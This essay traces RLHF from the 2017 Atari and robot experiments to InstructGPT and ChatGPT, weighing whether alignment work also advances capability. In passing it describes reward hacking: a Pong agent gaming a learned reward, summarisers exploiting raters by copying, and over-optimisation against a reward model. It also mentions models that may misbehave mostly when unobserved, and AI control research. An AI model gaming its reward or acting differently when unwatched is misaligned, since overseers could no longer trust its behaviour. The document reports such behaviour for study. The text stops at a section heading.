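# Do Alignment Advances Come From the Same Research as Capability Advances?

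## What the question means and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and say which is better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, published an early version in June 2017, and both presented it as safety work. They were worried about the goals that programmers give machines. Programmers often write a simple stand-in for a complicated goal, and according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a system that pursues the stand-in may behave dangerously. DeepMind (2017) announced the work as the first result of the two companies' collaboration on technical AI safety.

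Less than five years later, in January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a family of language models trained with RLHF, the default on its paid service for software developers. This was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Raters hired by OpenAI preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF has since become a standard step in making commercial chatbots.

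That result is hard to classify as only a safety advance or only a capability advance. If most alignment advances are like it, a plan to make AI safe before making it powerful would be difficult to carry out, because the people working on safety would keep making AI more powerful. The plan is more likely to work if RLHF is unusual.

### How a language model is made

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is a neural network made of many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes those strengths whenever the network's output on an example is wrong. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds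 of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has picked up a great deal about the world but has only learned to continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers that people have written. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely and the penalised ones less likely. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, which has learned to predict how highly a judge would rate an output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final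 answer to a maths problem is correct or a piece of code passes its tests.

OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps. First, raters wrote good answers to customers' requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, the raters compared pairs of model outputs, and the researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. All this took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pre-training, so OpenAI doubted that it had taught the model much that was new. The company described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out with prompts.

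That description may be out of date. Until about the start of 2025, most improvement came from bigger models and more pre-training. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. So post-training, the stage where developers apply RLHF, is now also a main source of new capability, and developers use reinforcement learning both to align models and to make them more capable.

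### Alignment and capability as properties of a system

Capability is what an AI system can do across many tasks when it tries. Alignment is the degree to which it tries to do what its developers or users intend. This is close to the definition in Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants. Suppose an AI goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator in fact prefers oranges. The AI has made a mistake, but it is aligned. Teaching it more about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned, because alignment in this sense depends on the AI's motives and not on its knowledge or ability.

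Christiano admits the definition is very imprecise. Nobody is sure how to apply words like "intention" to a neural network, and the question of alignment may be meaningless for a system too weak to recognise its operator.

Motive and skill are easy to separate in the story about apples, but much harder to separate in InstructGPT. When GPT-3 failed to follow an instruction, it may have been unable to, or it may not have been trying. OpenAI's talk of unlocking suggests that the model often had the ability but had never learned to use it on request. But the raters saw only outputs, so they may have preferred an answer because it reflected something like better intentions or because it showed a better grasp of the subject. The reward model learns from the choice either way. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that because users prefer smarter models, training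 on their preferences can amount to making models more intelligent.

Broader definitions of alignment increase its overlap with capabilities research, regardless of the evidence. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both ends, counts making AI systems reliable and securing beneficial outcomes as alignment work, which includes a good deal of ordinary engineering. A chess program that wins more games is doing more of what its programmers intended, but calling that an advance in alignment would settle the question by definition.

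### Why the two words fit research badly

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI, argues against defining alignment research as whatever makes AI more aligned and capabilities research as whatever makes it more capable. He gives three reasons why these terms don't carry over from systems to the research that produces them.

Ngo's most developed argument is that researchers can seldom sort work by its effects. Good research tends to link distant fields, often in ways that nobody sees until it is well under way. For example, physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on Earth. Ngo expects the same of any real breakthrough in understanding neural networks, and he gives examples from alignment. RLHF made language models more obedient and also better at carrying a task through coherently. Scalable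 oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, can catch misbehaviour, but developers will probably also want it for producing good training data. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may let researchers inspect what a model is doing and also get more capable behaviour from it. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for abstract mathematical work on goals and decisions, kept some of that work secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

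Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, so two people can agree about what a method did to a model but not about whether it helped. Those who think the problem is very hard tend to regard most existing work as useless or harmful, and Ngo cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, as an example. Christiano, however, has defended research on RLHF and on language models that act as agents.

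Ngo's remaining reason is that most machine-learning research belongs in neither category. He calls this work applications research because it improves performance on a fairly narrow task and is unlikely to generalise far. He thinks it makes popular comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading.

Sorting research by its effects is hardest for someone deciding what to fund next. It is easier with past work. For example, we can describe some of RLHF's effects on GPT-3 because OpenAI measured them. Ngo's argument therefore still allows us to study the history of particular methods, provided that "alignment" and "capability" still describe the systems and nobody assumes that a project's label predicts its results.

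Ngo would classify research by its focus and approach rather than by its effects. The focus can be on a model's average behaviour or on its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. He compares this with computer security, which ideally every software engineer would build in as a matter of course, but which in practice suffers unless it is some team's main job. The approach can be engineering, which aims to make things work, or science, which aims to understand how they work. Borrowing from the history of psychology, Ngo divides science into behaviourist research, which studies only what a system does, and cognitivist research, which studies the internal processes that produce the behaviour. He favours cognitivist research because he thinks nobody can deduce a system's motives from its behaviour alone. These categories, with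 an intermediate "pessimistic" column, form a grid that Ngo fills with typical examples.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (larger models, more data) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (withstanding hostile inputs) |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science (how training algorithms work) | Scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system could do) |
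| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's internal mechanisms) | Agent foundations (the theory of goals and decisions) |

Ngo then defines capabilities research as work near the top left corner and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with a spectrum in between. He says these placements are subjective. A review beneath Ngo's post suggests replacing "average case" and "worst case" with "fragile" and "robust". A fragile method is good enough if its users can tolerate failures and fix the method after each one, while a robust method is for situations where even one failure is unacceptable.

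The grid is a reasonable guide to what a researcher is aiming at, but it is less useful for predicting the research's effects. Agent foundations sits in the corner that defines alignment research, yet MIRI feared it would advance capabilities. RLHF, scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, the methods most often disputed for their side effects, all fall in the middle column, where the definitions are least decisive. Ngo does not seem to think the matter is settled. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), he still lists "alignment research" among the concepts too vague or confused to think clearly with.

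### Three ways the work can be joined

People who say that alignment and capability research are "the same" or "entangled" may mean quite different things.

People who say that alignment and capability advances come from the same research may mean that one technique improves both. The InstructGPT models followed instructions better than GPT-3 and made up facts less often, and both changes came from the same training. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of an agent with a better model of the world, which can do more and may also cause fewer accidents because it can foresee more of the consequences of its actions.

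Or they may mean that the same technique can be used for either. A reward model can learn almost any consistent judgement that people give it, so raters can reward honesty or code that runs with almost the same procedure. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that companies already use human feedback to improve search engines, advertising and machine translation, without any thought of alignment. Instruction-following can also serve either purpose. OpenAI warned that a model trained to follow instructions better may be easier to misuse, since some users ask for harmful things.

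The remaining possibility is that a result in one field becomes an input to the other. Ngo cites a study in which critics, language models that look for mistakes in another model's answers, found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been considered flawless. A tool for oversight can therefore also clean training data, which can then be used to train a more capable model. Capability advances also help oversight, since no one could have built such a critic before language models were good enough to spot the errors.

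These links leave developers with different amounts of choice. If one training run produces both gains, a company cannot keep the alignment gain without the capability gain. If a technique works for any target, a lot depends on who picks the target. If a result from one field has to be applied in the other, there is at least a delay, and somebody could decide not to apply it. A single method can be linked to capability in more than one of these ways, and RLHF probably fits all of them.

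### Alignment tax, capabilities externality and differential progress

An alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The tax is negative when alignment training improves performance. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT only on customers' tasks, the model got worse at some academic language tests. The researchers reduced this tax by mixing a small amount of GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning. Performance on the tests largely recovered, in several cases to above GPT-3's level. They wanted to reduce the tax because developers are less likely to adopt an alignment method that makes models worse at things people care about.

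A capabilities externality is a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the term with three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on some measure of safety but is no more capable. Model C scores higher than A on safety and is also more capable, and that extra capability is the externality. Work on truthfulness can produce this externality or avoid it. Researchers can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, which is a capability gain. They can also improve its honesty and its calibration (how well its confidence matches its chance of being right), which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

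The same result can be both a negative alignment tax and a capabilities externality. For example, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. This is good news for a company that wants its alignment methods to spread, because developers don't need to be persuaded to use a method that makes their models more useful. For Hendrycks and Mazeika, the same gain makes the effect on safety harder to judge, because a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

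Differential progress means advancing protective technology faster than the dangerous technology it protects against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. A simple example from biology is speeding up vaccines and slowing down biological weapons. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano applies the idea to AI, where it means work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general.

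It is hard to tell whether a method helps alignment more than capabilities, because honesty and reasoning ability have no common unit, so nobody can simply subtract one gain from the other. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers separately measure a method's effect on its safety goal and its effect on standard signs of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images, and report both. They cite anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data, as a field where people have made progress without much of an externality. On Christiano's wording, a method with a modest externality could still count as differential progress if it helped alignment enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer safety researchers to avoid externalities altogether.

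### Before, with or after: four dates

Differential progress is partly a claim about the order in which advances happen, and so is the common complaint that safety lags behind capability. Checking such claims requires at least four dates for each method: when someone had the idea, when someone first showed it working, when developers began using it routinely, and when the capability that made it necessary arrived. The last date may come before the other three.

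The idea behind RLHF is older than 2017. When OpenAI announced its work that year, it acknowledged that others had already explored learning from human feedback. The demonstration that led to later work was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published that June by Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues. They trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots using human feedback on about 0.1% of the agents' interactions, without access to the game's score or any other built-in reward. Routine use began between January 2021, when OpenAI offered an early trial version of InstructGPT on its service, and January 2022, when InstructGPT became the default.

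The capability arrived in 2020 with GPT-3, which could attempt almost any writing task but often did not do what the user had asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that making a language model bigger does not inherently make it better at following its user's intent. By these dates, RLHF was demonstrated three years before it was needed and came into routine use up to two years after, so both the claim that RLHF preceded the capability and the claim that it trailed behind can be right.

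The date of need is the hardest of the four to determine because it depends on which problem is meant. GPT-3 made something like RLHF necessary for a usable product. The danger OpenAI and DeepMind described in 2017 was that a system would pursue a slightly wrong goal. At its most serious, that danger requires systems far more capable than GPT-3. If the need is dated from the arrival of those systems, even the routine use of RLHF came early.

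## Learning from human preferences, 2015 to 2022

In 2015 many alignment researchers were trying to specify human values mathematically or to formally define properties such as corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Little of this work involved systems that anyone used. In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described earlier alignment research as rather abstract, made up of theoretical results, small artificial environments and experiments on public datasets.

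Christiano, who first wrote about learning from human evaluations that year, had a simpler plan. People would rate an AI's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and training would make the highly rated actions more likely. He didn't expect this to be enough, because people can misjudge consequences, and a system that behaves well in training might later do serious harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to work on these problems. But most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, had a more mundane objection, that human judgements are too expensive. A reinforcement-learning system may need thousands of hours of experience to learn a video game, which is too much to pay people to watch. Since the simple method looked impractical, few people were interested in the subtler ways it might fail.

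### Older work on learning from preferences

Researchers in other fields had already taught machines this way on a small scale. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a framework for training an agent with rewards given by a person. In 2011 Patrick Pilarski and colleagues had a person train the controller of an artificial limb driven by muscle signals. Between 2011 and 2014 Riad Akrour and colleagues built agents that learned from people's preferences between whole runs of behaviour. In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed asking about short stretches of behaviour instead, but they tested the idea only with simulated answers.

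Search engines had also learned from users' ratings and clicks how to rank results. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) traces its reward models to that work. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) goes back further, to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose.

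These were projects in robotics, interface design and web search, not AI safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano and other safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, follows the same basic approach as Akrour's group and credits its method of collecting feedback to Wilson's. Akrour's group had worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom, where they could assume that the reward was a simple sum of hand-chosen features. The 2017 paper describes its main contribution as scaling up. At this stage, then, alignment research drew on ordinary machine-learning research.

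### How RLHF works

RLHF needs a model that can already produce something worth judging. For example, researchers have a language model write two short summaries of the same forum post and ask a person which is better.

Researchers ask people to compare outputs because people are bad at giving consistent scores. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Two good raters would often use the scale differently, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the model's changing output.

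The next step is to fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single number, r, instead of a prediction of the next word. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the scores of two outputs into the probability that a person will prefer one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

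Here exp(r) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. Then exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. The training penalty, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training also pushes the two scores towards the person's answer nearly three times as hard if they pick B, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores should predict people's choices fairly well, including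 choices between outputs that nobody has compared.

Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Researchers therefore fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, set the average score of the human-written summaries in their data to zero.

The formula also treats all the raters as one person with slightly noisy opinions. If 73% of raters prefer A, the reward model learns a gap of about one point, whether everyone is a little unsure or two groups firmly disagree. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that reinforcement learning developed around control problems, such as using the least energy, where success has a clear definition. Human preferences have no such definition, and they change over time. Researchers kept much the same optimisation methods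 when they moved from control problems to language.

In the last step, the language model writes many summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers don't use the raw score as the reward. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(y) = r(y) − β log[p(y) / q(y)]

In this formula, y is an output, p(y) is the probability that the model in training would produce it, and q(y) is the probability that the original model would have produced it. Both probabilities depend on the post that the model is summarising. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so researchers call this the KL penalty.

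Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for news summaries. With that value, if training makes summary A 20 times as likely as it was under the original model, the penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 0.3, and A's reward falls from 1.5 to 1.2. If training makes A about 22,000 times as likely, the penalty reaches 1.0 and the reward falls to 0.5. Summary B's reward is also 0.5 if its probability hasn't changed, so shifting more probability from B to A no longer increases the reward.

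The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to continue stories cheerfully, using a program that detects positive product reviews in place of human raters. The model produced nonsense, including strings such as "easily easily easily". The penalty also keeps the model from converging on a single answer.

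Ziegler and colleagues also give the exact solution for maximising the penalised reward. The best model produces each output with a probability proportional to q(y) × exp(r(y)/β), which reweights the original model's outputs by their scores. An output that the original model could never have produced stays impossible. Training only approximates this solution, but the formula helps explain why OpenAI described InstructGPT as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. It also means that the result depends heavily on how good the original model is.

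Little of this mathematics is specific to safety. The preference formula comes from statistics. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from Natasha Jaques and others, who had used it in 2017 to tune models that generate sequences such as melodies, with rewards based on music theory.

### Backflips and Atari games, 2017

When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered testing the idea by having a program answer the comparison questions, to show that the number of questions was manageable. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

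In the experiments for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. Meanwhile, the agent kept training on rewards from the latest version of the reward model.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 answers from a program that knew the true reward did slightly better than those trained on that reward directly. The researchers thought this might be because the learned reward gave credit earlier, to behaviour that usually leads to success. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because the contractors who gave them were told to prefer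 clips in which the robot stood upright.

The agents did less well on the seven Atari games. The researchers collected 5,500 human answers for each game, and the agents learned something on most of them but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. On Qbert, the agent trained by humans never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained by humans beat the researchers' standard comparison algorithm, which rarely overtakes other cars by chance and so has little to learn from. The human raters gave credit for getting closer to other cars.

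The team also taught agents behaviours that had no obvious hand-written reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a researcher made in less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg, and an agent in Enduro learned to drive level with the other cars instead of passing them.

The cost figures were probably the most important result for anyone who thought human feedback impractical. They showed that it was affordable, at least for games and simulated robots. Training on an Atari game took about a day of computing, which cost around $25. Five thousand human answers took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The people cost about as much as the computers, so reducing the number of questions much further would have saved little.

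However, people had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected all of it at the start, agents learned to score well in ways nobody wanted. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. This was a small, harmless case of the failure that had worried the safety researchers, in which a system pursues a slightly wrong goal. It happened because the agent had reached situations that the reward model had never seen.

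The alignment researchers took almost all their methods from capabilities research. They used two existing reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots, mostly with settings that already worked well on ordinary tasks. They justified the project both by the worry that AI systems' objectives might not match human values and by the argument that reinforcement learning could have a much larger impact if it could handle goals that are hard to specify. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip from a person's judgement serves both purposes, because the robot does more closely what its trainer wants and also gains a new ability.

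### An attempt that came too early

Christiano wanted to move to language models next because he thought they were the most important place to study alignment. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher who was later the lead author of the papers on the company's first two GPT models. They used an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer, the design that all the GPT models use, was not out yet. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up, so they dropped it.

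This is the clearest case in the history of RLHF of an alignment project having to wait for a capability. Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, but OpenAI didn't publish one until September 2019. The method had already worked on robots, and Christiano had a motive to extend it and a collaborator skilled in language models. Most likely, the project still lacked a language model good enough to be worth steering.

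Two general-purpose tools arrived in the meantime. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Reinforcement learning usually alternates between letting the system act and adjusting it based on the results. Earlier algorithms of this type made one adjustment for each batch of experience, while PPO can safely make several. Schulman and colleagues tested it on simulated walking robots and Atari games and presented it as simpler and more widely applicable than the alternatives. Radford was one of the paper's five authors. OpenAI later used PPO for RLHF on language models, including InstructGPT.

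The other tool was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Geoffrey Irving had joined the company in mid-2017 and was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to start. In 2018, Irving set up a larger team to fine-tune language models with human feedback. He and Christiano both saw this as groundwork for debate and amplification, more ambitious methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems.

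Irving's team worked in parallel with the development of GPT-2, so it had to build a lot of infrastructure for scaling up and working with language models. It is harder here to tell whether capability work influenced alignment work or the reverse. The alignment team depended on GPT-2, but it also built the sort of tools any language-model developer would want. People also moved between the two kinds of work. Radford, Amodei and Tom Brown, later the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, are authors of the team's 2019 paper on human preferences.

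### The first language-model results, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a novel, and raters chose the most cheerful continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. Raters chose the best of four outputs each time, so they did not have to reread the same passage for every pair. The preference formula extends to four options with four terms in the denominator instead of two.

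The story tasks needed surprisingly little data. After training on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and training on 20,000 comparisons gave no better results. For cheerfulness, people preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time over the one trained with the product-review program, a ready-made automatic measure of happiness.

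In summarisation, a model trained with 60,000 human comparisons mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, skipping introductions such as "hello". Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, but liked them slightly less than those of a trivial program that copied the first three sentences of every text.

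Copying did keep the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked samples, the copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles. A model trained on human-written summaries copied less but was accurate on only 8 and 19, often because it mixed up names. The researchers had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and some raters seem to have checked for copied text as a quick way of confirming that a summary was accurate. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on which output was best, but with the hired raters only around 40% of the time. So the model had learned to produce what the raters rewarded, which was a bit different from what the researchers wanted.

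An accident during the project showed that the method can train bad behaviour as well as good. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English while training pushed it towards text the raters would score lowest. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

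Ziegler and colleagues say in their conclusion that their work matters for both capability and safety, so it would be hard to assign the project to only one kind of research. They argue that it matters for capability because copying human text doesn't teach a model to recover from its own mistakes, and automatic measures of quality are poor targets. They also argue that it matters for safety because people will have to explain complex values to AI systems in natural language.

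### Summaries that people preferred, 2020

Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. In its next paper, by Stiennon and colleagues, the team set out to do the summarisation task properly. Much of the improvement came from training the raters, answering their questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback. The team also stopped retraining the reward model continuously and collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to check. Raters now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

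The dataset contained 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The models were similar to GPT-3 but smaller, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. In the main test, people chose between a model's summary of a post and one written by the person who had posted it. They preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries about 65% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. Without further training, this model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

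These comparisons don't quite show that models learn better from preferences than from examples. The imitation models learned from Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, and these summaries vary a lot in quality. Collecting the feedback took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (the equivalent of one specialised chip running for 320 days). The team couldn't afford to spend as much on new, high-quality human summaries and train a model on those.

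Stiennon and colleagues also measured how far a reward model can be trusted. They trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time. The summaries improved at first. As the penalty weakened further, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, until the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In terms of the 2015 debate, the simple method had proved practical, and its more interesting problems were now visible in experiments.

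Capabilities research contributed in two ways. The paper thanks Ben Mann, Tom Brown, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah for training and evaluating the pre-trained models, and they are the first four names on the GPT-3 paper of the same year. Larger models also predicted human choices more accurately. Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the amount of human data raised it by about 1.1. Making language models bigger was therefore one way to model human preferences more accurately.

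The stated motives had hardly changed since 2017. Stiennon and colleagues mainly wanted to align AI with its designers' preferences. They regarded an inaccurate summary as a harmless, easily spotted example of mistakes that would become subtler and more dangerous in more capable systems. But they also noted that the method would work for any task where people can compare outputs, including translation, speech and music, and that somebody could use it to make a model more manipulative.

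### Into the product, 2021 to 2022

By the end of the summarisation project, Christiano thought the method seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models, and this effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left the company at the start of 2021 to return to theory. Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper at DeepMind, took over the remaining team. Lowe and Leike led the InstructGPT project together.

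The three training steps were the same as in the summarisation work, but applied to almost anything a customer might ask. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, choosing people who did well on a test of how they handled sensitive requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and compared outputs for 33,000. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts, which needed no human answers. For each comparison prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs, which was an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs.

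The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the language model it helped train had 175 billion. The researchers had found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, and the smaller one needed much less compute.

The best-known result is that raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of a few individuals.

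Part of this gain came from the example answers and part from the preferences. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 of the same size trained only on the example answers about 73% of the time. This suggests that the preference step made a substantial difference of its own, although we can't tell from this comparison how many more example answers would have had the same effect.

The model with 1.3 billion parameters could win without knowing as much as the one with 175 billion. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and most of them asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. On tasks like these, a modest answer to the question is better than a clever continuation that doesn't address it.

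Some of the improvement fits the ordinary meaning of alignment well. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, though its training data contained very little of either. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting. The researchers took InstructGPT's success on these tasks as a hopeful sign that a model could learn to follow instructions in general, beyond the cases that people had supervised.

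The training target differed somewhat from what the researchers cared about most, though. During training, they told contractors to put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful. In the final evaluation, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers explained that training a model to refuse would have required difficult decisions, which they left for later. The resulting model mostly followed instructions, and when instructed to be offensive, it was more offensive than GPT-3. Its behavior was closer to what users intended, which is how this history defines alignment, but that did not make it safe.

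The product also shaped the research. At first the contractors had to invent prompts, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI then put an early InstructGPT on its public testing page, customers began to type instructions, and their prompts became most of the training data for the next version. This gave the alignment researchers a steady supply of real requests and quick evidence of what worked, both of which the field had lacked in 2015. The researchers acknowledged that they were also aligning the model with what paying customers wanted. For most of the project, OpenAI chose those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks.

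Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still treats InstructGPT's three stages as the canonical version of the method, although RLHF is now one part of post-training alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. By 2022, OpenAI's RLHF software served as both an alignment strategy and an engineering tool. Casper and colleagues distinguish between these two roles and call for a closer look at how they are related.

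In 2022 the InstructGPT team also made a commercial argument for alignment research. Training with human feedback had cost little compared with training GPT-3, and it had improved results on customers' tasks more than a hundredfold increase in model size had. Although the objection to human feedback in 2015 had been that it cost too much, the team concluded that investing in the alignment of existing models was, for the moment, more cost-effective than training larger ones.

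## Did preference training speed up the race? The dispute after ChatGPT

In late November 2022, ten months after InstructGPT became the default for its paying developers, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free. It was made from a GPT-3.5 model, an updated version of GPT-3, with the same three training steps as InstructGPT and only slight differences in the data (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies from conversations with the model. Within a few months, Microsoft had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI, and *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) described a new gold rush around language models.

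This was awkward for researchers who had developed RLHF out of worry about powerful AI. If their method had made ChatGPT a success, they had helped bring that AI closer. In January 2023, Christiano defended his part in the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed his defence in the comments.

They were arguing about what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on whether we imagine removing ChatGPT, RLHF, or only Christiano's research. Christiano's post was about research done between 2017 and 2020, while Habryka's objection was mostly about ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success may have owed as much to the free website or the stronger underlying model as to RLHF, so we can't use an estimate of its effect as an estimate of RLHF's effect, let alone that of Christiano's research.

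### Christiano's case: it would have happened anyway

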